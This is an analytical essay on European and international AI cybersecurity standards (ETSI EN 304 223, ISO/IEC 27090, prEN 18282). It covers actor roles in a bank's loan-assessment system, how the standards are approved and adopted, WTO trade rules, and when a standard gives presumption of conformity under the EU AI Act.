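ETSI's definition of Affected Entities seems to describe the wrong people. Read literally, "not directly affected" includes people who have no connection to a bank's AI system but excludes an applicant whose loan the system turns down.

The phrase about Affected Entities is not a misprint in one edition, because the same words appear in the UK Code of January 2025, in TS 104 223, which ETSI (2025) published in April, and in the later European Standard. ETSI kept the phrase even though it edited the table of roles between the Code and TS 104 223, adding the references to the AI Act and extending System Operators to cover "ongoing maintenance".

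According to the consultation response, respondents complained that "end-user" left out technology affected by AI and consumers who feel the effects of a system's creation or use, so the UK government added a group for those "not directly affected". The drafters probably thought of End-users as the people directly affected and wanted a name for everyone affected indirectly. Deloitte's *Navigating the AI frontier* reads the Code this way and describes the group as "only indirectly affected".

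So the wording looks deliberate but badly chosen. Changing it to "indirectly affected" would solve the problem for the shepherd but not for the loan applicant, because a refusal affects her directly even though only the bank's staff use the system. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, has the same problem because it defines affected stakeholders as entities "indirectly affected" by AI. NIST's wording, "directly or indirectly", covers the applicant. The British government says it brought its definition of end-users closer to NIST's, and it could have done the same here.

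The definition of Affected Entities has little practical effect for now, because only one of ETSI's 72 provisions mentions them. That provision recommends that Developers and System Operators support End-users and Affected Entities during and after a security incident. A company that helps everyone harmed by an incident does not need to work out who counts as an Affected Entity.

### The bank's loan system

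The table gives the roles in the bank example. Some are matters of interpretation, especially for the cloud company.

| Actor | EN 304 223 | AI Act and prEN 18282 | ISO/IEC 22989 | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that released the model | Developer | Provider of a general-purpose model, but not of the loan system | AI producer (AI developer) | Third-party entity |
| Data supplier | Data Custodian | No operator role; perhaps a supplier under Article 25 | AI partner (data provider) | Third-party entity |
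| Cloud company | None, or System Operator if it deploys or maintains the model | No operator role; a supplier under Article 25 | AI provider, if it offers an AI platform | Third-party entity, if it does development work |
| Bank | Developer, System Operator and Data Custodian | Provider and deployer | AI producer and AI customer; arguably AI provider | Several actors, one for each task |
| Loan officers | End-users | None of their own | AI users | End users |
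| Applicants | None that clearly fits | None of their own | AI subjects | Affected individuals |

The bank is a provider under the ordinary definition because it built an AI system from a model and put the system into service for its own use. Article 25 would matter if the bank had instead bought a finished office assistant, which was not high-risk, and started using it to judge loan applications. That change of purpose would also make the bank the provider.

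The system is high-risk because it assesses people's creditworthiness. The Act makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. In the closest scenario in ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a mid-size software company further trains an open-access classification model on additional datasets and hosts the result as a fraud detection system. The bank would have the same ETSI roles whether it detected fraud or assessed loans, because those roles do not depend on a system's purpose. Under prEN 18282, switching from assessing loans to detecting fraud could take the bank outside the scope clause.

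Both the bank and the data supplier can be Data Custodians. The supplier decides who may use its records and looks after the originals, while the bank controls the copy it trains on. ETSI expects several Data Custodians and mentions public databases as another source of data.

The cloud company's role depends on what it sells. If it rents out only bare servers, it is outside ETSI's groups, but ETSI says the contracts of such "cloud service operators" should support the customer's compliance. If it installs the model and keeps it running for the bank, it provides the kind of "contractual service" that makes a business a System Operator.

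A loan applicant's role can change with the design of the website. If she answers the questions of the bank's chatbot herself, she is a consumer using an AI system and therefore an End-user, so the bank owes her guidance and information about her data. She is not a user of the system if a loan officer types in her details.

### Three duties

**Testing before release.** ETSI requires Developers to test, as part of a security assessment, every model or system they release to System Operators or End-users. The company that released the model must therefore test it, and the bank must test the fine-tuned system before its loan officers get it. As a System Operator, the bank must also test before deployment, but it can do both tests at once.

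These tests should take place "with support from Developers". The bank is a Developer and can support itself, but the company that released the model is also a Developer. Read literally, the provision means that company would have to support everyone who deploys a downloaded copy, which it cannot do for a model with a million downloads. This is probably one of the provisions ETSI meant when it called some of them less applicable to open-source models.

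Under prEN 18282, the bank alone is responsible because it is the provider. NIST's advice to separate builders from verifiers would be useful, since nobody outside the bank would necessarily notice if the team that fine-tuned the model also verified it.

Developers shall provide security updates "where possible" and notify System Operators, who shall deliver them to End-users. Suppose the company behind the model discovers a backdoor in the weights and publishes a corrected version. It doesn't know that the bank has a copy, so it can only post a public notice. The bank can't simply swap in the corrected weights, because it fine-tuned its own model from the faulty ones. It has to fine-tune again from the corrected version, which makes the bank the Developer that provides the update.

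The AI Act leads to the same conclusion more directly. It makes the provider responsible for a high-risk system's cybersecurity throughout the system's life, so the bank, as the provider, has to watch for such notices. The cloud company patches its own servers, and how quickly it must do so depends on its contract with the bank.

**Telling users about known threats.** When Developers cannot resolve a threat, ETSI requires that it "shall be communicated to System Operators", who shall then tell End-users. The requirement does not specify who must tell the System Operators, but it is presumably the Developers. At the bank, this means one department informing another. The bank must then tell its loan officers, for example, that hidden text in an applicant's payslip could influence the assessment.

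Applicants who deal only with a loan officer are told nothing, because they are not End-users. Under the AI Act, the provider instead informs the deployer through the instructions for use, and prEN 18282 has a clause on documenting them. Here the bank is both provider and deployer, so it writes the instructions for itself. They will help only if the bank passes them on to the staff who read the payslips.

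### Whether duties fall between the roles

In the consultation on the British code, 109 people and organisations answered a question about its roles. The UK government reports that 62% agreed with the roles and 29% did not. The most common request, from both supporters and opponents, was for more roles. Cloud companies are an obvious candidate. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, says the AI supply chain rests on computing capacity, models and software libraries, and data, and that the security of the players involved varies considerably. The survey of experts grouped suppliers of computing power, cloud services and data into one role, infrastructure providers. ETSI has a group for those who look after data but none for those who supply computing power.

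The bigger problem is that roles overlap, which adding more roles would not solve. Of ETSI's 49 provisions with a "shall", 19 apply to Developers and System Operators together, or to whichever of them is involved. These include duties to analyse threats, secure access and plan for incidents. When two companies share a duty, each can assume that the other has done it. The wording can make this more likely, as when it assigns the assessment of needs and risks before creating a system to "a System Operator and/or Developer".

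ETSI allows a single entity to hold multiple roles, and Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance software, notes that ISO/IEC 22989 contains the same principle. This works well inside the bank. Because the bank is both Developer and System Operator of the loan system, it cannot pass a shared duty to anyone else, and an auditor knows whom to ask. However, the UK Code's table lists an organisation that creates an AI system for in-house use as a Developer only, although by the Code's own definitions it would normally be a System Operator too. A bank that relied on the table could miss its duties as a System Operator.

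This answer helps much less when different companies hold the roles. Suppose the data supplier finds out, a year after the sale, that somebody had tampered with its loan records. As a Data Custodian, it has to protect its data and keep an inventory, but none of ETSI's provisions clearly requires it to warn the bank. The rule about communicating threats doesn't name Data Custodians, and ETSI requires Developers to include a Data Custodian in discussions about data needs only if the custodian is part of their own organisation. Under the AI Act, the supplier has no operator role, so any duty to warn would have to come from the written agreement.

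The Act's approach has an advantage here because it makes one provider responsible for the whole system, and that provider cannot shift the responsibility to anyone else. But the bank, as that provider, may be unable to detect tampering that happened before it received the records. ACT | The App Association's *AI Roles & Interdependency Framework* (2024), from a trade group for app makers, argues that responsibility should go to those with the knowledge and ability to reduce a risk. On that principle, the supplier should check the records and the bank should check what the model has learned from them. ETSI comes closer to this than the Act does, but leaves it less certain who is responsible when both checks fail.

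Contracts can close most of these gaps. ETSI requires due diligence on external providers and recommends making sure that those providers follow the standard too. The bank should go further by naming the company responsible for each shared provision and setting a deadline for the supplier to report any tampering. A gap remains with the company that released the model, because the bank's only contract with it is the licence that came with the download.

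## How a technical specification becomes a European Standard, and how both relate to ISO standards

ETSI published its provisions for securing AI as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and as a European Standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025. A contract that requires a data supplier to follow these provisions has to name a document, though the supplier's duties are the same in both. The documents differ in who approved them and what national standards bodies then have to do with them. ISO/IEC 27090, the international standard on threats to AI systems, was developed through a different process and has a different status in Europe.

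### What EU law means by a standard

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), which governs European standardisation, defines the types of document in its second article:

- A **technical specification** "prescribes technical requirements to be fulfilled by a product, process, service or system".
- A **standard** is a technical specification that a recognised standardisation body has adopted for repeated or continuous use, and "with which compliance is not compulsory".
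- An **international standard** is a standard from ISO, IEC or the International Telecommunication Union (ITU).
- A **European standard** is a standard from ETSI, CEN or CENELEC.
- A **harmonised standard** is a European standard that one of those three bodies adopted because the Commission requested it for the application of EU product law.
- A **national standard** comes from a national body that an EU member state has notified to the Commission.
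- A **European standardisation deliverable** is any other technical specification that ETSI, CEN or CENELEC adopts for repeated use.

In law, every standard is a technical specification, but a document that ETSI calls a Technical Specification is not a standard. TS 104 223, for example, is a European standardisation deliverable. The legal term also covers documents from outside the standards bodies, because the definition sets no requirement for who writes a specification or how it is approved. The British government's Code of Practice probably qualifies, and a list of security requirements that a large bank writes for its suppliers might too. A public authority that asks bidders to follow "a technical specification for AI security" may not realise that they could choose a document no standards body has approved.

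ISO/IEC 27090 fits the definitions poorly because it contains guidance and no requirements, while a standard in the legal sense has to prescribe "technical requirements". Read literally, the regulation excludes it, even though it is labelled an "International Standard". Nobody seems to apply the definition that strictly, and the looser reading is defensible, since compliance with any standard is voluntary and a voluntary requirement differs little from advice. But a lawyer could cite the definition's wording to argue that ISO/IEC 27090 cannot serve as a standard.

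NIST is not on the list of recognised bodies, so its taxonomy of attacks is not a standard in EU law, even if committees borrow from it. The British national body lost its place on the list when the United Kingdom left the EU, because no member state can notify it.

### One text, five versions

EN 304 223 began as advice from security agencies. In November 2023, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Guidelines for secure AI system development* with its American counterpart, CISA, and agencies from 16 other countries. Companies including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic contributed. The guidelines describe a well-run organisation in the second person ("You know where your assets reside") and have no numbered requirements.

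The British government turned this into a draft code with numbered provisions and published it in May 2024 in *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*. It already planned to take the text to ETSI, and hoped to do so that September. The final Code came out in January 2025, after 80% of respondents had endorsed the plan for a code followed by a global standard. According to the *AI cyber security code of practice* (2025), the government would update the Code to match whatever ETSI published.

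| Date | Version | Who approved it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Guidelines for secure AI system development | Security agencies and ministries from 18 countries |
| May 2024 | Draft Code of Practice | UK government, for consultation |
| January 2025 | Code of Practice | UK government |
| April 2025 | TS 104 223 | ETSI's committee for securing AI |
| December 2025 | EN 304 223 | National standards organisations, by weighted vote |

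ETSI turned the Code into a technical specification (TS) in less than three months. It could do this because the technical committee that writes a TS also approves it, as ETSI's *NSOs Guide* (2023) explains. Only ETSI members sit on the committee, and countries do not vote.

A European Standard takes longer than a technical specification. At least four ETSI members have to propose it. Once the committee has a draft, it goes to every national standards organisation, which has 90 days to consult companies, officials and other interested parties in its country. Each organisation combines the comments in one document and casts one vote for its country, with larger countries' votes carrying more weight. If ETSI then holds another vote on a revised draft, that vote lasts 60 days.

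For EN 304 223, the consultation and vote ran in more than 30 countries from 8 September to 8 December 2025, and ETSI adopted the standard on the closing day. The document's history lists a single round, so the national bodies probably raised nothing that ETSI thought serious enough to reopen the text. The leftover reference to "the voluntary Code" remained in the adopted version.

At ETSI, a TS can be a first step toward a European Standard, as it was here. CEN's *Technical Specifications (TS)* also allows a committee to publish a TS after a draft European Standard has failed to win approval. A buyer therefore cannot tell from the "TS" on a cover whether the text may still become a European Standard or has already been rejected as one. CEN and CENELEC also hold a consultation and count weighted national votes before they adopt a European Standard. Their draft on the cybersecurity of high-risk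 systems, prEN 18282, reached the consultation in May 2026.

### Whether "should" became "shall"

Every numbered provision has the same "shall" or "should" in ETSI's European Standard as in the UK government's final Code, so the requirements did not become stricter as the text rose in status. All changes between "shall" and "should" happened earlier, during the UK consultation.

The NCSC described an organisation that "can restore to a known good state" after an attack. In the draft Code of 2024, the UK government made this a requirement, so that System Operators "shall have the ability" to do it. In the final Code they only "should ensure" that a known good state can be restored, and ETSI kept the weaker verb. A hospital whose diagnostic model might be poisoned must still write a disaster recovery plan that covers attacks on AI, and test a recovery plan for the system. It could conform with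 a tested plan that does not restore a clean copy of the model, though such a plan would have little obvious purpose.

The rule on treating risks, by contrast, became stricter. The draft recommended that System Operators "should seek to apply controls" to the risks they found. The final Code and both ETSI documents require them to apply controls, although they may still consider cost.

Several other features of EN 304 223 make more sense beside the 2024 draft:

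- The draft told organisations to review their security training content at least every six months. "Regularly" replaced the deadline, so a company that reviews it every three years can now argue that it conforms.
- It required safeguards around a model's outputs that did not themselves rely on AI. The final Code has a recommendation on human oversight in that place.
- End-users were "not expected or required to implement this Code". The government then deleted that sentence and named End-users among those who shall protect sensitive data, which is the origin of their one binding duty.

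ETSI did change some wording. It replaced "may" with "can" where the Code describes something that is possible, such as Developers sharing their log of changes to prompts. It also changed the sentence that introduces the Code's provisions on deployment, which says organisations "should also consider" testing a system before deployment, into a note. This change has little effect, because the principle on testing already makes the test compulsory for anyone who claims conformity.

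Two cross-references in TS 104 223 (ETSI, 2025) point to the wrong place. One sends readers to clause 5.2.2 for open-source provisions. It comes from the 2024 British draft, where it pointed to principle 6, on which that clause is based. In that draft, principle 6 at least mentioned training data from public sources and directed readers to further provisions on it. The government dropped the cross-reference from the final Code, so ETSI's drafters must also have used an earlier version. The other cross-reference sends readers to clause 5.2.3 for "details on securing data", but that clause is about supply chains. The British draft referred at that point to separate environments for sensitive data, which provision 5.2.2-3 now covers, so "5.2.3" is probably a typo for "5.2.2-3".

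### The references that stopped being compulsory

The most important difference between ETSI's two versions is in the list of references. In TS 104 223, ETSI listed 21 outside documents as normative, meaning "necessary for the application" of the specification. They included a superseded second draft of NIST's risk management framework, the beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an Amazon white paper and a software toolkit from Nvidia. Read literally, this meant a small company had to gather all 21 before it could apply the specification, with no explanation of how to use them.

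EN 304 223 lists the same 21 documents, but all of them are now informative. This improvement gives the bank a good reason to name the EN when it writes ETSI's provisions into a contract with its data supplier, because a supplier bound to the TS could reasonably ask whether it had also agreed to follow OpenAI's framework.

### What the new rank changed

ETSI gave national bodies until 31 March 2026 to announce the European Standard in their countries. They then had until 30 September to publish it as a national standard or formally endorse it, and to withdraw any national standard that conflicted with it.

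A national body can meet the first of these duties by publishing an identical text, either in the original language or in translation, or by issuing a short notice with the standard's number, its title and where to find it. Estonia's version of the ETSI standard, EVS-EN 304 223, has been valid since 31 December 2025, according to the Estonian catalogue. Slovenia's version is dated 2026.

Suppose Denmark's standards body had published a baseline for AI security in 2024 that let developers skip security testing for small models. EN 304 223 requires developers to test every model they release to others, so the Danish body would have had to withdraw its standard. It could not have written a similar replacement, because ETSI imposes a "standstill" on national work that could prejudice a European Standard. The standstill normally starts while the European Standard is being prepared and lasts until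 ETSI withdraws that standard or ETSI's General Assembly lifts the standstill. A Danish committee that disagrees with EN 304 223 therefore has to try to change it at ETSI.

These duties come from ETSI's rules and its agreement with the national organisations. EU law requires national bodies to withdraw conflicting standards only where the European one is harmonised, and EN 304 223 is not. National organisations from European countries outside the EU can also sign the agreement, vote and take on the same obligations. The British body therefore has to give EN 304 223, a text that came from the British government, the status of a British standard.

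The position of a technical specification (TS) is less clear. ETSI's guide applies the rules on standstill and national publication to both ENs and "European standardisation deliverables", a term that in law includes a TS, but the rule on withdrawing conflicting standards mentions only ENs.

### What it did not change

Like the TS, EN 304 223 is voluntary for companies unless a contract or a law refers to it. Only standards bodies have a duty to adopt it. National adoption makes such references a little easier because a Danish official, for example, can cite a Danish standard instead of a document from an institute in France.

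The vote also did not make EN 304 223 a harmonised standard, which would need a request from the Commission. The Estonian catalogue lists "None" under the directives or regulations that the standard supports. A maker who follows the standard therefore gets no presumption of conformity, the legal advantage that a harmonised standard can bring.

ETSI's *A world first* (2026), a magazine article about the standard, takes a more favourable view, arguing that the new status brings wider adoption, makes the standard more credible and aligns it with EU law, including the AI Act. Wider adoption is plausible, since dozens of national catalogues now carry the text. Whether the standard is more credible is a matter of judgement, since national bodies examined the provisions but left them unchanged. The claim about alignment doesn't follow, because the provisions are the same as in April 2025 and so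 fit the AI Act no better than they did then.

ETSI could not simply relabel the standard if the Commission changed its mind. Standards that the Commission requests go through a separate procedure, in which only the national bodies of the European Economic Area (the EU countries plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) vote. Britain, where the text originated, would have no vote. The rules ETSI (2026) issued in September still keep the two procedures separate.

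### The international route

ISO/IEC 27090 took about four years, from 2022 to October 2026. Its stages were the usual ones for a text from the joint committee of ISO and IEC:

1. National members vote on a proposal for new work. At least five of those that take an active part in a large committee have to offer experts.
2. The experts write working drafts. ISO/IEC 27090 was at this preparatory stage in March 2023.
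3. The members of the subcommittee comment on a committee draft, sometimes on several.
4. A draft International Standard goes to all national members for a 12-week vote. For ISO/IEC 27090 this was the 46-page draft of 2025.
5. A final draft follows if the text has changed in substance. Members have eight weeks to accept or reject it, and can no longer rewrite it. The final draft of ISO/IEC 27090 dates from June 2026.
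6. ISO and IEC publish the standard, in this case on 14 October 2026.

A draft passes if at least two thirds of the votes from active members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against, not counting abstentions. If 30 countries vote, all of them active members, with 21 in favour and nine against, the draft fails despite 70% support, because nine is more than a quarter of 30. Each country has one vote, so Luxembourg's counts as much as China's.

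The comparison with ETSI's eleven months from Code to European Standard is a bit unfair, because ETSI started with a finished text. Counted from the security agencies' guidelines, EN 304 223 took 25 months. The committee for ISO/IEC 27090 took longer but also changed more, narrowing both the title and the scope, whereas the wording of ETSI's provisions hardly changed from one rank of document to the next. It is hard to tell from outside whether that is because the British text was good or because the review was not thorough.

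ISO and IEC members don't have to adopt an International Standard or withdraw national standards because of it. Within Europe, EN 304 223 therefore has more effect on national catalogues than ISO/IEC 27090, even though far more countries could vote on the ISO/IEC text.

### How an ISO text becomes European

An International Standard can also become a European Standard. CEN has worked with ISO under the Vienna Agreement since 1991. CENELEC works with IEC under the Frankfurt Agreement of 2016, which replaced an earlier agreement signed in Dresden. Both agreements are meant to avoid duplicating work. Under the Vienna Agreement, ISO or CEN leads the work on a text, and the members of both organisations vote on it in parallel. The Frankfurt Agreement works similarly, with IEC normally in the lead. CEN and CENELEC can also adopt a finished international standard later by a vote of their own members.

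A standard's number shows each adoption. DIN EN ISO/IEC 27001, for example, is the information security standard that ISO and IEC wrote, CEN and CENELEC adopted, and Germany's DIN published. The general AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, became a European Standard in the same way in 2023. If CEN and CENELEC adopt ISO/IEC 27090, their members in 34 countries will have to publish it and withdraw conflicting national standards, but it will still contain only guidance.

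### Why JTC 21 wrote its own texts

CEN and CENELEC's AI committee, JTC 21, uses this route for some of its work, but it decided against joint development with ISO and IEC for two of the standards that matter most for the AI Act. Instead, it is writing its own standards on risk management (prEN 18228) and quality management (prEN 18286). International standards on both subjects already existed. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risk, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an organisation's management of AI.

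The main reason is that ISO standards and the AI Act treat risk differently. ISO's general definition of risk is the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and in practice the objectives are those of the organisation using the standard. The AI Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If a firm's recruitment software wrongly rejects some older applicants, but few of them complain and the firm's clients are happy, an assessment based on the firm's objectives could rank this as a small risk and accept it. The Act requires the provider to start from the harm to the applicants.

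A joint project would also give countries outside Europe a vote on a text meant to support an EU law, and they could delay it or trade away a clause the Act needs. International standards have to suit countries with very different laws, so a committee cannot easily write one around the articles of a single regulation.

The case for joint work is mostly about cost. Companies that sell in Europe, Japan and Brazil would rather have one management system than two, and many have already paid for certification to ISO/IEC 42001. European countries vote in the international committee too, and could have argued there for a broader definition of risk. CEN and CENELEC could also have adopted the international text and added a European annex covering what was missing.

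JTC 21 seems to have been right to write its own risk management standard, because adding an annex to an ISO standard would not easily change whose losses the rest of the document covers. The case for a separate quality management standard is weaker. Many of the Act's requirements in that area, such as documented procedures and clear responsibilities, are ordinary management practice, so ISO/IEC 42001 with a European supplement might have been enough.

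For cybersecurity, the committee wrote prEN 18282 as a European text but borrowed definitions from the draft of ISO/IEC 27090.

### What world trade rules require

The World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade limits how member governments use standards. It separates technical regulations, which are compulsory, from standards, which are voluntary. When a government writes a technical regulation and a relevant international standard exists or is nearly complete, it must use that standard as a basis, unless the standard would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to reach a legitimate aim, such as safety or national security. A regulation that serves such an aim and follows international standards is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

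The EU has lost a case under this rule. It had reserved the name "sardines" on tins for one European species, while an international food standard allowed other species to share the name if the label identified them. Peru, which exports a different species, complained, and in 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body found that the EU should have used the international standard as a basis for its regulation.

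The agreement describes an international body as one whose membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members, without naming ISO or IEC. A WTO committee added principles in 2000, including openness, transparency and consensus. In a 2012 dispute about tuna labels, the Appellate Body refused to treat an agreement on protecting dolphins as the work of an international standardising body, because countries could join only by invitation.

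In its announcement of EN 304 223, as an industry news site reproduced it, ETSI calls the document "a first globally applicable European Standard (EN) for AI cybersecurity" and credits the national vote with giving it "a broader international scope". "Globally applicable" is accurate as a description of who can use the standard, because nothing in the provisions depends on European law and anyone can download the text for free. ETSI also has more than 900 member organisations from over 60 countries (ETSI, 2026).

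Under the trade rules, whether a standard counts as international depends on who can take part in the decision. Companies from anywhere can join ETSI and help to write a draft, but only European national organisations vote on an EN. ETSI cites this vote as a source of international scope, although it is the most European part of the process. ETSI's *Standards making* explains that all full and associate members can vote on another type of document, the ETSI Standard (ES). An ES would have given an American or Japanese member a vote, though it would not have obliged any country to adopt the text. EU law recognises only ISO, IEC and ITU as international bodies, so it does not treat ETSI as one.

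Suppose that Kenya made EN 304 223 compulsory for AI systems in banks. An exporter could object that Kenya should have used ISO/IEC 27090 instead. Kenya could reasonably reply that ISO/IEC 27090 contains only guidance, which a bank supervisor cannot enforce, so it is not an effective basis for a compulsory requirement. But Kenya could not claim the presumption in favour of international standards merely because ETSI calls its standard global. If Kenya only recommended EN 304 223, the rule on technical regulations would not apply.

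The agreement also has a code of good practice, under which standards bodies should build on international standards that exist or are nearly finished. While ETSI's national vote was under way in late 2025, ISO and IEC already had a complete draft of ISO/IEC 27090. ETSI's 25 references include ISO/IEC 22989 and ISO/IEC 27001 but not that draft. The omission is defensible, because the draft contained no requirements that a baseline could have adopted. However, a company using both documents has to match ETSI's provisions to the ISO/IEC list of threats itself. ETSI does report mappings to NIST's Cyber AI Profile and to Singapore's guidelines on AI security.

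## When a standard counts as proof of compliance with the EU AI Act

Any standard can help a provider argue that its AI system complies with the AI Act, but only a harmonised standard that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal gives a presumption of conformity. As of early December 2026, the Commission has not cited any AI security standard there, and the first high-risk systems must comply in a year.

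### What Article 15(5) requires

Under Article 15, high-risk AI systems need an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. The fifth paragraph deals with cybersecurity:

- The system must be resilient against unauthorised third parties who exploit its vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance.
- The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks.
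- Where appropriate, the solutions must include measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples or model evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

A bank that uses AI to assess loan applications can learn from this that it needs measures against poisoned loan records, but not how many records to check or how much poisoning its checks have to catch. The lack of detail is deliberate. Since 1985, EU product laws have set "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards, as the European Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions.

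### From a request to the Official Journal

A standard acquires its legal effect in six steps:

1. The Commission requests it. For the AI Act, the Commission sent CEN and CENELEC a request in May 2023, when the Act was still a proposal, and replaced it in June 2025 with one that fits the final law. On its question-and-answer page about AI standards, the European Commission lists ten requested subjects, including cybersecurity.
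2. The AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, JTC 21, writes a draft. Commission officials attend its meetings and explain the law, but they don't draft or vote.
3. The committee adds an Annex ZA, which matches clauses of the standard to requirements of the Act.
4. National bodies comment and vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
5. The Commission compares the standard with the Act and with its own request.
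6. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins.

CEN and CENELEC can therefore sell a finished standard for months before it gives anyone a presumption, and the Commission may never cite it.

Annex ZA of prEN 18282, the draft standard on cybersecurity, is three pages near the end. CEN-CENELEC labels it informative because it contains nothing for a provider to do. It is still useful for a lawyer to read early, since it shows which parts of Article 15(5) the presumption of conformity could cover. Its title refers to the requirements "aimed to be covered" because the Commission, not the drafters, decides whether the standard covers them.

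The Commission will use its own staff for this review of the AI standards. It previously used outside consultants for such assessments, and standards often turned out to have faults that prevented citation. In February 2025, about a dozen officials practised on all the AI drafts that existed then. The Commission also has seven officials registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. Another comes from the Commission's cybersecurity unit. The Commission describes that official as less actively involved, even though cybersecurity is one of the ten subjects.

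The Commission can also cite a standard with restrictions. In January 2025 it cited three standards on the cybersecurity of internet-connected radio equipment, such as smart cameras and baby monitors, but did not extend the presumption of conformity to devices that let users go without a password. The manufacturer of such a device still has to prove that it complies with the law, even if it follows the standards. The European Parliament or a member state can object after citation that a standard does not fully meet the legal requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

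### What the presumption does

The European Commission says this shifts the burden of proof, because the authorities have to disprove conformity. Suppose the Commission has cited the final version of prEN 18282 and the bank has followed it. A regulator suspects that somebody has poisoned the loan records, and the bank shows that it applied the clauses on data poisoning. The regulator then has to show that the bank did not follow the standard, or that the system does not meet Article 15(5) anyway. Without a cited standard, the bank would have to explain why its checks were good enough.

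Article 40 of the Act limits the presumption of conformity to the requirements that a standard covers. The introduction to prEN 18282 leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, but the duty of resilience in Article 15(5) applies to any vulnerability an attacker might exploit. For example, Article 15(5) is relevant when a thief uses an administrator's stolen password to change a bank's model, though prEN 18282 mostly does not address such an attack. The final Annex ZA should make this limit explicit, since a provider who sees "Article 15(5)" listed there could easily assume that the standard covers the whole paragraph.

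Under Article 82, an authority can order measures against a high-risk system that endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, even if the system complies with the Act.

For some products, applying a cited standard also affects who assesses them. A provider of a system that identifies people by their faces may assess its own system only if it has applied cited harmonised standards or the common specifications described below. Otherwise, an outside body must assess it. The bank may assess its own loan system whether or not it applies them.

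### Why EN 304 223 is not enough

A software company might tell its customers: "EN 304 223 is a European Standard on AI security, so following it proves that we comply with the AI Act." For this to be right, all of these statements would have to be true:

- EN 304 223 is a European Standard.
- European Standards give a presumption of conformity.
- EN 304 223 covers what Article 15(5) requires.
- A presumption amounts to proof.
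- A system that meets Article 15(5) complies with the Act.

EN 304 223 is a European Standard, but that status does not by itself give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. European Standards exist for thousands of products and services, and most have no connection with any EU product law. The Commission has neither requested EN 304 223 nor cited it.

It is less clear whether EN 304 223 covers everything that Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires. The two overlap a good deal, since ETSI's provisions deal with poisoning, adversarial attacks and the theft of confidential information. But ETSI lets organisations weigh cost and their own risk tolerance, so a bank that loses little money on wrongly refused loans could leave the risk of wrong refusals untreated and still conform to the standard. It could then break the AI Act, which is concerned with the harm to applicants.

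Meeting a standard does not prove compliance with the EU AI Act. Even if EN 304 223 gave a presumption of conformity, an authority could rebut it.

Cybersecurity is only part of the Act. Article 15 also covers accuracy and robustness, and other articles require risk management, good data, logging, transparency, human oversight and a quality management system. JTC 21 is writing separate standards for these. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) describes a technical report in preparation that will explain how the standards fit together. A provider that wanted a presumption of conformity for all the high-risk requirements would need to meet most of these standards.

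The company could truthfully say: "We follow EN 304 223, which supports our case that the system meets part of Article 15."

### What EN 304 223 can still show

Providers do not have to use harmonised standards, cited or not. Annex IV of the Act sets out what the technical documentation for a high-risk system must contain. A provider that has not applied cited standards must describe in detail how its system meets the requirements, and must list any "other relevant standards" it has applied. A provider that has applied EN 304 223 or the guidance in ISO/IEC 27090 can list it there.

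The records a company keeps for EN 304 223 are more useful than the standard's name on a list. The table shows how fully those records cover the five groups of threats in Article 15(5).

| Threat in Article 15(5) | What a provider can show from EN 304 223 | What it still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Data checks, and records of where public training data came from | That the checks would catch realistic poisoning, including in data it bought |
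| Model poisoning | Hashes for model components, and a new evaluation of any outside model | That the evaluation could reveal a hidden backdoor |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | A design meant to withstand adversarial attacks, and security tests | How well the system did in the tests, and why that is enough for its use |
| Confidentiality attacks | Protection for confidential weights, and controls on outside access | That outputs do not reveal training data, a check ETSI only recommends |
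| Model flaws | Security tests, a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, and updates "where possible" | Which flaws it looked for, since ETSI does not define the term |

In each row, the records help to show that a measure exists, but they are weaker evidence that it is strong enough for a system that decides who gets a loan. A regulator will probably spend most of its time on whether the measure is strong enough, so the bank should write down its reasons when it chooses a measure rather than after an incident.

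EN 304 223 can also help show what competent organisations normally do. The Act requires providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. A standard that national bodies in more than 30 countries have voted on is reasonable evidence of that state of the art, at least for basic measures. A bank that fell below ETSI's baseline without a good reason would struggle to defend that choice.

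### Where the standards stand

CEN and CENELEC have missed every deadline the Commission set for the standards. The standards were first due in April 2025 and then in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing last updated in October 2026.

Two months after the second deadline passed, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC agreed on emergency measures aimed at having the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two changes. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then comment on them. A draft approved at the public enquiry could skip the formal vote that normally follows.

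If a draft takes this shortcut, JTC 21 will address enquiry comments only in the next version of the standard. The first edition of prEN 18282 could therefore keep its awkward definitions of cybersecurity and data poisoning, even if reviewers pointed out the problems in the summer of 2026.

There is still a reasonable case for the shortcut. Providers need time to apply a standard before the law takes effect, so a slightly flawed text in early 2027 would help them more than a better one in 2028. The Commission can also refuse to cite a clause that falls short. The shortcut would be harder to defend if national bodies had raised serious objections to the text's substance and JTC 21 published it unchanged.

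The enquiry on prEN 18282, a CEN-CENELEC draft standard, opened in May 2026. People in Germany could comment from 15 May to 15 July. CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced the result, and in October the European Parliament still described the standard as under development.

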